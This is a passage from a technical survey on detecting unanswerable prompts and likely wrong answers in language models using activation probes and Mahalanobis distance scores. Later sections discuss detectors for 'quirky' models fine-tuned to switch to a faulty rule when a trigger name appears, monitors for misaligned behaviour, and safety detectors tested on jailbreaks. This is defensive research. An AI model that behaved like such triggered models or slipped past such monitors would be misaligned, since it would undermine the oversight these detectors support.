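Heindrich and colleagues show how the method of constructing unanswerable prompts affects transfer. They trained a probe on Gemma 2's activations for 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 prompts and compared it with features from sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. On held-out SQuAD 2.0 prompts, the probe was 85–90% accurate and the best single features were about 80% accurate.

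They then tested both on four other datasets:

- The equations set gives values for some variables and asks for a result. In an unanswerable item, n and u have values, but the final line asks for n × t.
- IDK asks short questions in the style of SQuAD 2.0, such as where an arrest took place when the passage mentions only the arrest.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its creators made the unanswerable ones by pairing a question with the passage of a similar question.
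- The celebrities set asks the ages of people mentioned in one-line articles, such as Gerard Butler and the unknown "Tania Scott".

The probe did well on the equations at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20. It did fairly well on IDK and poorly on BoolQ. It also did badly on the celebrities, although a few of the sparse features succeeded there. Each of these datasets has a feature that separates its two classes with more than 80% accuracy, so even where the probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 did badly, the activations contained the information it needed.

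The pattern makes sense if the probe learned to detect facts missing from the supplied text. An equation with an undefined variable lacks a needed fact, as does a passage without the answer. The celebrity articles never state anyone's age, so such a probe should flag the famous actor as well as the stranger. The actor's age is labelled answerable, so the probe may have generalised correctly and failed only because this dataset defines answerability differently.

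Heindrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe trained on 2,000 prompts from BoolQ, which has only one type of unanswerable prompt, and it sometimes performed considerably worse on other datasets. They suspect this is because BoolQ's unanswerable prompts pair questions with mismatched passages. A probe can recognise these from the change of subject, without checking whether the passage contains the answer. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions stay on the passage's subject, so they lack that cue. Builders who create unanswerable prompts by swapping passages should also include some made in other ways, such as by deleting a sentence or changing a detail in the question.

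Transfer also varied with the training sample. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different random selections from SQuAD 2.0, and their accuracy on other datasets differed widely, even though the probes pointed in very similar directions. The threshold may explain part of this variation, because accuracy depends on it and a small change in direction can shift all the scores on a new dataset to one side of it. Rewording the instruction around the SQuAD 2.0 passages in five ways made little difference, so testing a probe with new prompt templates gives almost no evidence about how well it transfers to new data.

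### From single prompts to dialogue

A user often supplies the details of a task over several messages, and the system has to decide at each turn whether it has enough to answer. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations, covering school maths, short Python functions and sentences written from data records. In one, the user has baked six trays of muffins and wants to know how much money selling them will raise. Later messages give the number per tray, the price, and the share set aside for donation. The conversation counts as unanswerable until the user has given all the necessary details. Each turn has its own label, so the benchmark has 1,661 test cases.

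For four of the six models, Kamiński and colleagues applied the probes trained on single prompts to the activations after each user message. The table shows the results alongside those of probes retrained on the conversations. The researchers kept all the turns of a conversation in the same fold, so no conversation appeared in both training and test data.

| Model | Single-prompt probe, best layer | Retrained on dialogue | Retrained, comparing turns with the same number |
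|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.784 | 0.927 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.774 | 0.935 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.789 | 0.925 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.845 | 0.934 | 0.79–0.86 |

The figures for the single-prompt probes overstate their performance. Those scores come from the first layer or two, where the activations still mostly reflect the surface of the text. In the middle and late layers, where the probes do best on single prompts, AUROC was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models. Turns with enough information tended to score as more unanswerable than turns without it. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.20 into 0.80, but a builder needs labelled conversations to know the sign is wrong.

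The frozen probe's scores also crossed the threshold too soon. In 74–98% of conversations, they did so one or two turns before the user had said enough. Probes trained on maths transferred best to dialogue, and those trained on questions that nobody can answer transferred worst.

Retraining fixed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.925–0.935, but a turn's position in the conversation explains much of that success. Early turns are usually unanswerable and final turns usually answerable, so the fraction of the conversation that has passed predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.934 on its own. A deployed system can't calculate that fraction because the number of remaining messages is unknown, but a probe could pick up related cues such as the length of the context.

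Comparing only turns with the same number removes the effect of position in the conversation, and AUROC then falls to 0.76–0.86, with averages of 0.79–0.81. A word-count classifier applied to the user's messages reaches 0.79 on this comparison and 0.91 overall. The retrained probe is therefore barely better than word counts, even though word counts were nearly useless on the single-prompt maths problems. One reason may be that these conversations are scripted and cover only a few types of task, so certain phrases signal that the user has given the last necessary detail. Natural dialogue is less regular, and nobody has yet shown which classifier works better on it.

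The dialogue direction lay 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the single-prompt directions. The model's own replies are part of the reason. When Kamiński and colleagues left them out of the context, the single-prompt probe improved from 0.789 to 0.829 on Granite, but the angle shrank only from 81.2 to 78.6 degrees. Their 384-token limit also cut off 17–63% of replies, depending on the model. At the same turn number, the frozen probe's AUROC differed by up to 0.15 between contexts with and without a shortened reply. That difference is too small to explain the failure in the later layers, but large enough to affect comparisons between models.

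### Predicting correct answers from the question

Probes for correctness face the same transfer problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activation at the end of an answerable question predicts that the model will answer it correctly. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for wrongly answered TriviaQA questions from the mean for correctly answered ones. For comparison, they trained a classifier on text embeddings of the questions from a separate OpenAI model, which contain no information about the tested model's activations.

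| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Text-embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (matched) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did better on matched data in five of the six models but lost most of its advantage on other datasets. A builder who looked only at the TriviaQA results would have chosen the wrong detector. The direction could also be found with few labelled questions. It performed solidly with 160, and about as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540.

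Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the direction's failure on GSM8K to a difference between factual recall and arithmetic. That explanation seems too broad, because the direction worked well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?". GSM8K problems take several steps, and before the model has written any of them, its activations may contain little information about whether a later step will go wrong.

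Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, provide some support for this. They read activations after the model reached an intermediate answer in its reasoning, and trained small neural networks, many of which reduced to linear probes, to predict whether that answer was right. With a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on the harder MATH dataset, and one trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K. Both are close to the 0.84 and 0.82 scored by probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Such a probe can be used to stop a model from reasoning for too long, but it runs too late to help decide whether the model should start answering.

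How well correctness probes transfer also depends on the model. Kazei trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using his own questions, TriviaQA and another trivia dataset, PopQA. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common class. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage collapsed. He notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tends to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

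These probes are a poor substitute for an answerability detector, although correctness and answerability overlap. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to the questions with the lowest correctness scores. Those questions were hard but had known answers. A question with a missing quantity may resemble an easy one, and the experiment does not show that it would score low.

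### Predicting transfer from the probes' directions

Testing every frozen probe on every dataset shows which transfers fail, but not why. To investigate, researchers often train a probe on each dataset and measure the angles between the probes' weight vectors, assuming that probes with similar directions behave alike. The ordinary angle can be misleading, because the ten SQuAD 2.0 probes of Heindrich and colleagues had similar directions, yet some transferred better than others.

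Ying and colleagues replace it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For an existing probe with weights u, a reference probe with weights v trained on the new dataset, and the covariance matrix Σ of all the new dataset's activations, it is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

This similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new prompts. It is close to 1 when the weights differ only in directions along which the new activations barely vary, because the scores are then almost the same. A difference along a direction with large variance makes the scores diverge, even when the ordinary angle between the weights is small. Kamiński and colleagues' whitened angles use the same idea. For probes of the form Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means, the formula gives the cosine between the whitened mean differences.

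Ying and colleagues tested the measure on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Within each model, layer and subject area, they plotted a probe's AUROC on a new dataset against that probe's similarity to the reference probe. A straight line explained at least 93% of the variation, compared with 6% to 72% when they used ordinary cosine similarity.

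Their derivation shows why the line is nearly straight. Let s be the distance between the two class means along the existing probe's direction, measured in standard deviations. AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as in the idealised calculation for matched data. If the new dataset's classes are very far apart along the best direction, the similarity is s/√(4 + s²). Both rise steeply with s at first and then flatten, so most of the curvature cancels when one is plotted against the other. Similarities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.79.

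Those values may be too optimistic for unanswerable prompts, because they assume the very large class separations that Ying and colleagues estimated. If the best probe on the new dataset has an AUROC of 0.95, their full formula gives an AUROC of 0.72 instead of 0.79 for a similarity of 0.5. The straight line also fits less well when the reference probe is a difference in means, where it explains 79% of the variation, and the simulated results curve away from it when one class is much more common than the other. None of the 24 datasets concerns answerability, so the relationship still needs to be tested on unanswerable prompts.

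A builder can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will work on unlabelled prompts, because training the reference probe requires labels from the new dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction without labels, but have not tried it. With labels, the builder can measure the old probe's AUROC or train a new probe. The measure is more useful for diagnosis, since it can show that two probes score the new prompts in the same way despite having different weights, or differently despite having nearly the same weights.

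## Testing a distance score when the prompts change

A distance score is fitted without unanswerable prompts, so it can't learn features specific to one kind of unanswerability, as a probe can. It still depends on its reference set, and a builder can test how much by scoring prompts from another source without refitting anything.

### Four ways a prompt can differ

Suppose the reference set consists of answerable questions about encyclopaedia passages. The table shows four prompts a user might send and the distance score each would probably get.

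| Prompt | Familiar? | Answerable? | Likely distance | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tax form with the income left blank: how much tax is due? | No | No | High | Abstains, correctly |
| A passage that says when a bridge opened: when did it close? | Yes | No | Ordinary | Answers, wrongly |
| The same tax form, filled in: how much tax is due? | No | Yes | High | Abstains, wrongly |
| The bridge passage: how many people will cross it in 2090? | Yes | No | Ordinary | Answers, wrongly |

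The gate makes the right decision only on the incomplete tax form, and it would abstain just as readily on the completed one.

An unanswerable question is hard to detect with a distance score when its prompt is nearly identical to an answerable one. Suppose the passage reads "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway tracks." One question asks in what year the bridge opened, and another asks in what year it closed, which the passage doesn't say. The two prompts differ in a single word. Their activations at the last token still differ in a useful way, since the labelled direction of Lavi and colleagues caught more than 80% of unanswerable prompts on matched data. But the subject of the passage and the form of the question can outweigh this difference in a distance score.

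Suppose that removing the answer moves an activation three standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. If the answerable prompt lies at position z along that direction, the squared distance changes by (z + 3)² − z² = 9 + 6z. This is positive unless z is below −1.5, so the unanswerable prompt is more distant in 93% of pairs. But a gate compares a single prompt with a fixed threshold, not with its partner, and for the same shift in 4,096 dimensions the idealised AUROC was only 0.53. This argument is theoretical, and there appears to be no published test of a distance score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. The only measurement on familiar questions that nobody can answer comes from Du's ten factual pairs, where the gap was small.

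A narrower reference set removes some of the unrelated variation. *LPDS* fits a separate reference set for each problem, using 200 correct responses to variations of that problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance then predicts wrong answers on maths, finance and engineering problems with an AUROC of 0.74–0.80. Distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour reaches 0.65–0.71. These results are much better than those of Agnimo and colleagues, whose reference sets covered whole tasks. However, the score requires a finished response, and the activations may add little information beyond the response's text. Counting the token edits between a response and the most similar correct one gives an AUROC of 0.70–0.78.

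### Near and far shifts

Researchers who test distance scores on unfamiliar text usually distinguish near shifts, such as news from another publisher, from far shifts, such as chat messages instead of news. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles and scored texts from five other sources. They compared plain and relative Mahalanobis distance with a logistic regression trained to separate BBC articles from general web text. The table shows each method's AUROC for distinguishing each source from BBC articles when it uses only the input's activations.

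| Score | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | 38 news publishers (near) | Reddit stories (far) | Forum threads (far) | Chats (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Trained classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

All three scores detect far shifts almost perfectly, but plain distance does much worse on near shifts, which can still cause serious errors. For example, the BBC model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". It also assigned slightly higher probabilities to its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than to its summaries of BBC articles, so its confidence did not help detect the problem.

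The classifier has the best AUROC on near shifts, but its scores for near and far sources largely overlap. Relative distance places other news between the BBC and the chats, which is more useful to a builder who wants to tolerate small shifts.

Text from a new domain can still score as close to the training data, as a translation model in the same study shows. The model was trained on a standard English–French collection and tested on texts from several other domains. Relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the Koran but only 0.389 on legal texts, where plain distance and the classifier also did no better than chance. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more of their distinct words with the training data (48.8%) than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so a low distance was a reasonable guide to quality. A low distance would be misleading for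 a maths problem with a missing number, which also has familiar vocabulary.

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries of 100 articles or conversations from each of four sources. When they pooled the sources, relative distance on the input had a rank correlation of 0.336 with quality. Among BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.015. The score separated sources the model handled well from those it handled badly, but was almost useless for finding the BBC articles the model would summarise badly. An abstention test that mixes sources could likewise overstate how well a score finds bad outputs within a single source. The gap was smaller for translation, where the correlation was 0.195 for the pooled sources and 0.147 within the familiar one.

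Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran the test on decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder. They used LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and took the activation at the last token. For far shifts, the reference set was either newsgroup posts or sentences from film reviews, and the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size.

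The near-shift tests used banking and travel requests from a dialogue dataset. Each set was split by intent, so that requests to make a transfer might be familiar and questions about a balance unfamiliar. AUROC was 0.90–0.96. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the 7B model's score also accepted 57% of unfamiliar banking requests and 68% of unfamiliar travel requests. For the 65B model, these figures fell to 26% and 18%. Cosine distance, which ignores the covariance matrix, did about as well, so estimating that matrix added little here.

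The far-shift results also apply to unfamiliar prompts that have answers. Liu and colleagues' example of a text far from the film reviews is an easy question, "Who was the first American in space?" With the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, Mahalanobis distance accepted at most 0.7% of unfamiliar ones on average. A gate with that threshold would have refused nearly every question like this. Almost perfect detection of unfamiliar text is therefore undesirable in an abstention gate, unless the system should refuse everything outside its domain.

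### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

Other researchers have used the same scores to detect models that are behaving abnormally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and apply a faulty rule when the name Bob does. Its detector fits a Mahalanobis distance on Alice's easy questions and is tested on separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both groups are harder than the reference set, so difficulty alone can't separate them. An abstention test likewise needs answerable and unanswerable prompts that are equally far from the reference source.

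A detector could also succeed just by noticing the name, because any name other than Alice was unfamiliar. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names of each type. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others of each type. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance then did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition.

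With the new names, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B, and local outlier factor had 0.85. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.74 and 0.76. The choice of formula made little difference, since the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. A simplified relative distance did worse than the plain distance in preliminary tests, so the advantage Ren and colleagues found for relative distance does not extend to every target.

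The task made a much larger difference. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had an average AUROC of 0.86–0.97 on the arithmetic datasets for both models. On Llama, the average was 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for sentiment, although fine-tuning had taught the model Bob's rule on both. In one dataset of science questions, the mix of answers also shifted by accident. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Mistral's detectors averaged only 0.52 on this dataset. They averaged 0.91 on the population questions, which had a similar shift, so a change in the mix of answers doesn't always make detection fail.

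Johnston and colleagues also separated out the questions on which Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral detected Bob slightly better on these questions (0.83) than on those where his answer is wrong (0.79). The score evidently responds to the unusual name or the unusual way of computing the answer rather than the error. It could therefore help with abstention if unanswerable prompts also put the model into an unusual mode. The experiment can't show whether they do, because the model was deliberately fine-tuned to have this mode.

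### Detecting unsafe content

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) directly compared distances with a probe for unsafe content in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted several scores on about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested the scores on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. They also trained a linear probe with labelled unsafe examples. The table compares this probe with Mahalanobis distance. The last two columns show the share of unsafe examples detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

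| Model | AUROC, distance | AUROC, probe | Detected, distance | Detected, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.982 | 26.4% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.972 | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.990 | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.983 | 64.1% | 94.2% |

At a usable false-alarm rate, the distance score missed about half or more of the unsafe examples on five of the six models, even though an AUROC of 0.9 looks close to the probe's. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several centres instead of one, had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on three models and a lower one on the other three.

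These distances did much better than the idealised calculation would suggest for a small shift, probably because unsafe content differs from safe content in many ways at once. Its topics and tone are different, and attacks often have strange formats. Chen and colleagues also used the activation at the last token of the model's response. Some of those responses were probably refusals, which would look unusual among ordinary answers. A detector that runs before the model answers cannot use the response, and a prompt about a bridge's closing date has no unusual topic or tone. The results therefore support the probe's advantage on familiar data, but they probably overstate how well a distance score would detect unanswerable prompts.

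### Length, template, language and genre

Anything that changes an activation can raise its distance. If the answerable and unanswerable test prompts also differ in length, template, language or genre, a good AUROC may come entirely from those differences.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how much length can matter. One of the scores Saghir tested measures how the activations of a text's tokens spread out and drift between layers. With Qwen3-0.6B, it separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. He then matched the two classes by length, grouping messages into bands by number of tokens and drawing equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each band. The AUROC fell to 0.530. On attempts to jailbreak a model, matching reduced the same score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455. Differences in length can also hide a signal. Another score's AUROC on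 the spam data rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching. For Saghir's own distance score, matching kept only 30% of the spam data, so the result describes only lengths that both classes share.

The other confounds need different checks:

| Confound | Check |
|---|---|
| Length | Compare equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts from each length band |
| Template | Put the same answerable questions into both templates and compare their scores |
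| Language | Translate familiar answerable prompts and count the false alarms |
| Genre | Score answerable prompts of the same length from the new source |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) include a language check of this type in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark tests detectors of misaligned behaviour, and one of its datasets is 500 harmless conversations that they machine-translated into Swahili. Translation leaves the request unchanged, so additional alarms must come from the language or from translation errors. A builder testing abstention should also confirm that the model can answer in the new language.

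The genre check matters most, because unanswerable prompts often come from a different source than answerable ones. In the tax example, the builder should score completed forms as well as incomplete ones. Suppose completed forms score above encyclopaedia questions with an AUROC of 0.95, but incomplete forms score above completed ones with an AUROC of 0.52. The score then detects tax forms rather than missing information. Comparing only incomplete forms with encyclopaedia questions would have hidden this problem, because the AUROC would have been about 0.95.

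### When the ranking runs backwards

Some of the problems Saghir found remained after he controlled for length. He summarised each text with nine features of how its activations change between layers, and fitted a Mahalanobis distance on ordinary tweets. On hate speech of matched length, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as more ordinary than the rest. A linear classifier trained on labels reached 0.644 with the same features. The results were similar for toxic chatbot conversations (0.457 against 0.656) and ironic tweets (0.435 against 0.614).

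The cause was a difference in spread, as in the earlier example with unequal variances. If a group of prompts has mean ν and covariance C, its average squared distance from the reference mean μ is

E[MD] = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre. The centre of the hateful tweets was farther away than that of ordinary tweets, which added 0.38 to their average. But they were also more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08.

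To test this explanation, Saghir moved the hateful points away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545, although the uncertainty interval still included 0.5. Spam is more spread out than ordinary messages, and this had been helping the score, so equalising the spread lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

Reversal is possible but not typical. Of ten other datasets that Saghir examined, five gave results clearly above chance, five were inconclusive and none was clearly reversed. His models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tests concerned unanswerable prompts. Many datasets of unanswerable prompts are made with a single editing procedure, so their prompts could easily be more alike than the answerable questions in a varied reference set, which could reverse the score. A builder can detect a reversal only by scoring some labelled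 prompts.

### Why having no labels doesn't remove the dependence

Even a very large reference set can leave out ordinary kinds of text. Chen and colleagues added harmless texts from two new sources to their safe test examples: everyday descriptions to complete, and conversations with a helpful assistant. One of their own scores measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Its AUROC fell from 0.76–0.94 on familiar safe text to 0.27–0.75 with the new texts included. In three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the score tended to rank unsafe content as more normal than safe text. The score could not overfit to unsafe examples because the reference set contained none, but the set also lacked text from the two new sources.

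A change of source can harm a distance score even when answerable and unanswerable prompts remain equally far apart. Use whitened activations, and let m be the shift from the reference mean to the new source's answerable prompts. Let δ be the further shift from answerable to unanswerable prompts, with length D. Unanswerable prompts then exceed answerable ones in average squared distance by

‖m + δ‖² − ‖m‖² = D² + 2m·δ.

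On matched data, m is zero and the difference is D². If the new source moves prompts in the opposite direction to δ, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Suppose answerable prompts move to −4 along δ, and unanswerable ones lie 3 higher, at −1. The unanswerable prompts are now closer to the reference mean, which in 50 dimensions reduces the idealised AUROC from 0.72 to about 0.18.

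A linear probe that points along δ still ranks these prompts correctly, because the change of source lowers both classes' scores by the same amount. Its threshold would be wrong, but its AUROC would be unchanged. A real probe's AUROC can fall when δ itself changes from one kind of unanswerability to another, as poor transfer between some kinds shows. But for a pure change of source, the probe does better than the distance score in this calculation, even though the distance score used no labels.

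One remedy is to add the new source to the reference set, much as Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they no longer count as unusual. This reduces false alarms, but it can also make unanswerable prompts look familiar. Suppose that along some direction the original reference prompts are centred at 0 and unanswerable prompts at 3, each with a variance of 1. That direction adds an average of 10 to an unanswerable prompt's squared distance, compared with 1 for a familiar prompt. If we add an equal number of prompts from a new source centred at 4, also with a variance of 1, the combined reference set has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. The direction then adds an average of only 0.4 to an unanswerable prompt's squared distance. The average for familiar prompts is still 1, so unanswerable prompts now look more typical than familiar ones.

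Keeping a separate mean for each source reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since a prompt at 3 is close to the new source's centre at 4. The builder therefore has to retest the score after every addition to the reference set, using labelled prompts from the old sources as well as the new one.

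## Scores that combine distances with labels

Testing a distance score properly requires labelled examples, which can also improve the score. The simplest way is to use the labels to choose the reference set and keep the distance formula unchanged. The other designs in the table use labels to determine more of the score, and they generally need more labels.

| Design | What the labels decide | Labelled examples |
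|---|---|---|
| Distance from selected examples | Which activations count as familiar | The familiar class only |
| Regression on distances | The reference set and the weight of each layer | A few hundred answers are often enough |
| Difference in means after removing shared directions | Which directions to remove, then one direction in what remains | 800 prompts in the main test |
| Difference between two distances | The centre and spread of each class | Thousands per class, or fewer after compression |

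### Regression on distances from every layer

Vazhentsev and colleagues average the distances of an answer's tokens separately in every layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per answer. A regression then learns how much each number should count:

1. Collect answers with a quality mark for each, and split them into two parts.
2. From the good answers in the first part, compute the mean and covariance matrix of the token activations in each layer.
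3. For each answer in the second part, compute the average token distance in each layer. Compress these distances to ten numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations that vary most.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts poor quality from the ten numbers.
5. Recompute the means and covariance matrices using both parts.

The distances are compressed because they are similar across layers, and a regression on near-duplicate inputs tends to overfit. The exact number of components mattered little above five.

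The split also keeps the regression from treating every new answer as unusually distant, which would happen if it were trained on the same tokens as the covariance matrix. Suppose token activations are Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, and the covariance matrix is estimated from 10,000 tokens. Those tokens have an average squared distance of about 4,096, but new tokens from the same source average about 6,900, because the matrix fits its own sample too closely.

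One way to add the model's own confidence is to give the regression the sequence probability as an extra input. The other, a hybrid, fits the regression on distances alone, then combines its score with sequence probability using settings tuned on the second part of the data. The table shows PRR on matched data for Llama 3.1 8B, with relative distances throughout. Quality is measured by accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and by AlignScore for the rest.

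| Dataset | Sequence probability alone | Regression on distances | Regression on both | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

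On news summaries, medical questions and school maths, nearly all the gain over sequence probability comes from the distances. But on TriviaQA, the distances alone reach a PRR of 0.39, and adding them to sequence probability raises PRR by only 0.01. MMLU is the only dataset where combining the distances with sequence probability is far better than using either alone.

The regression on distances also beats SAPLMA, the neural network trained directly on activations, on seven of these eight datasets, even without output probabilities. This is limited evidence for using distances as inputs, because SAPLMA is a weak baseline. A well-regularised logistic regression did better than SAPLMA on the false texts of Lee, Seo and Lim.

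### The same scores on a dataset left out of training

To test transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained each score on 400 answers from every dataset but one and tested it on the remaining one. They used AlignScore as the training target throughout. The table shows PRR for four of the eight methods they compared. ROUGE-L, a second quality measure, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

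| Test dataset | Sequence probability | Hybrid | Regression on both | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (ROUGE-L) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SamSum (AlignScore) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 | −0.10 |
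| Mean rank among eight methods | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

The hybrid has the best mean rank, but ranks don't show how small most of the differences are. Without MMLU, its average PRR is 0.37, compared with 0.36 for sequence probability, which needs no labels, so its advantage comes mostly from MMLU. Oddly, the hybrid scores higher on MMLU when trained on other datasets (0.77) than when trained on MMLU itself (0.61). The settings chosen on MMLU may have been poor.

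Under the same conditions, SAPLMA, a trained classifier, falls from 0.48 to −0.10 on MMLU and from 0.39 to 0.09 on SciQ. The regression on distances and probability declines less, but on TruthfulQA it drops below half of what sequence probability achieves alone. A regression trained on datasets where distances are informative can give them too much weight on datasets where they are misleading.

The comparison can't show whether the distances make the hybrid robust, because both combined scores include sequence probability and no score uses distances alone. On five of the seven results, the hybrid is within 0.04 of sequence probability, as one would expect if its performance came mostly from the probability. The gains on SciQ and MMLU suggest that the distances help there. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise care in using the method beyond the data it was trained on.

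A separate test on individual claims in long answers shows more clearly how much the distances contribute. With Mistral 7B, the regression on distances detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647, and a score based on output probabilities reached 0.716. The hybrid of the two reached 0.750, which is 0.034 higher than the probability score alone. SAPLMA did no better than guessing (0.489).

The method adds 5–8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sample several answers add 315–700%. Although it uses every layer, training it on 200–500 labeled answers gave results only slightly below those from 2,000–5,000 on most datasets.

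A developer could adapt the design to abstention by computing one distance per layer at the last prompt token and fitting the regression to answerability labels instead of answer quality. Sequence probability would not be available before the model generates an answer, so the adapted score would have to rely on the distances, the part of the design with the least evidence of transfer.

### Removing what answerable prompts have in common

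Du and Hu instead treat the directions in which the activations of answerable prompts vary most as noise, remove them, and look for the effect of answerability in what remains. Their method reads the activation before the model generates anything and predicts whether the prompt has an answer, so it is well suited to deciding whether the model should abstain.

They first run PCA on the activations of answerable training prompts and keep the 100 directions with the most variance. If the columns of V are those directions, the remainder of an activation h is

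r = (I − VVᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix. They then compute the difference in means from the remainders, scale it to length one, and call it d. A new prompt's score is the cosine of the angle between its remainder and d:

score = r·d / ‖r‖.

Du and Hu's method is similar to Mahalanobis distance but cruder. It gives the 100 most variable directions a weight of zero and leaves the others unscaled. Dividing each direction by its variance, as Mahalanobis distance does, would magnify thousands of directions with tiny variances.

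In the earlier example with two numbers, removing the first number, which varies more, raises the AUROC of the difference in means from 0.81 to 0.92, close to the 0.94 of logistic regression. But if the gap on the second number disappears in a new dataset, the AUROC after removal falls to 0.5, while the ordinary difference in means would still reach 0.76.

Du and Hu built maths and code datasets of 800 pairs each and used half the prompts for training. Removing the 100 directions raised the average AUROC across the 22 combinations of model and dataset from 0.907 in the full space to 0.939, with improvements in 19 of them. A difference in means computed only within the removed directions still reached 0.890, so those directions contain plenty of information about answerability as well as noise.

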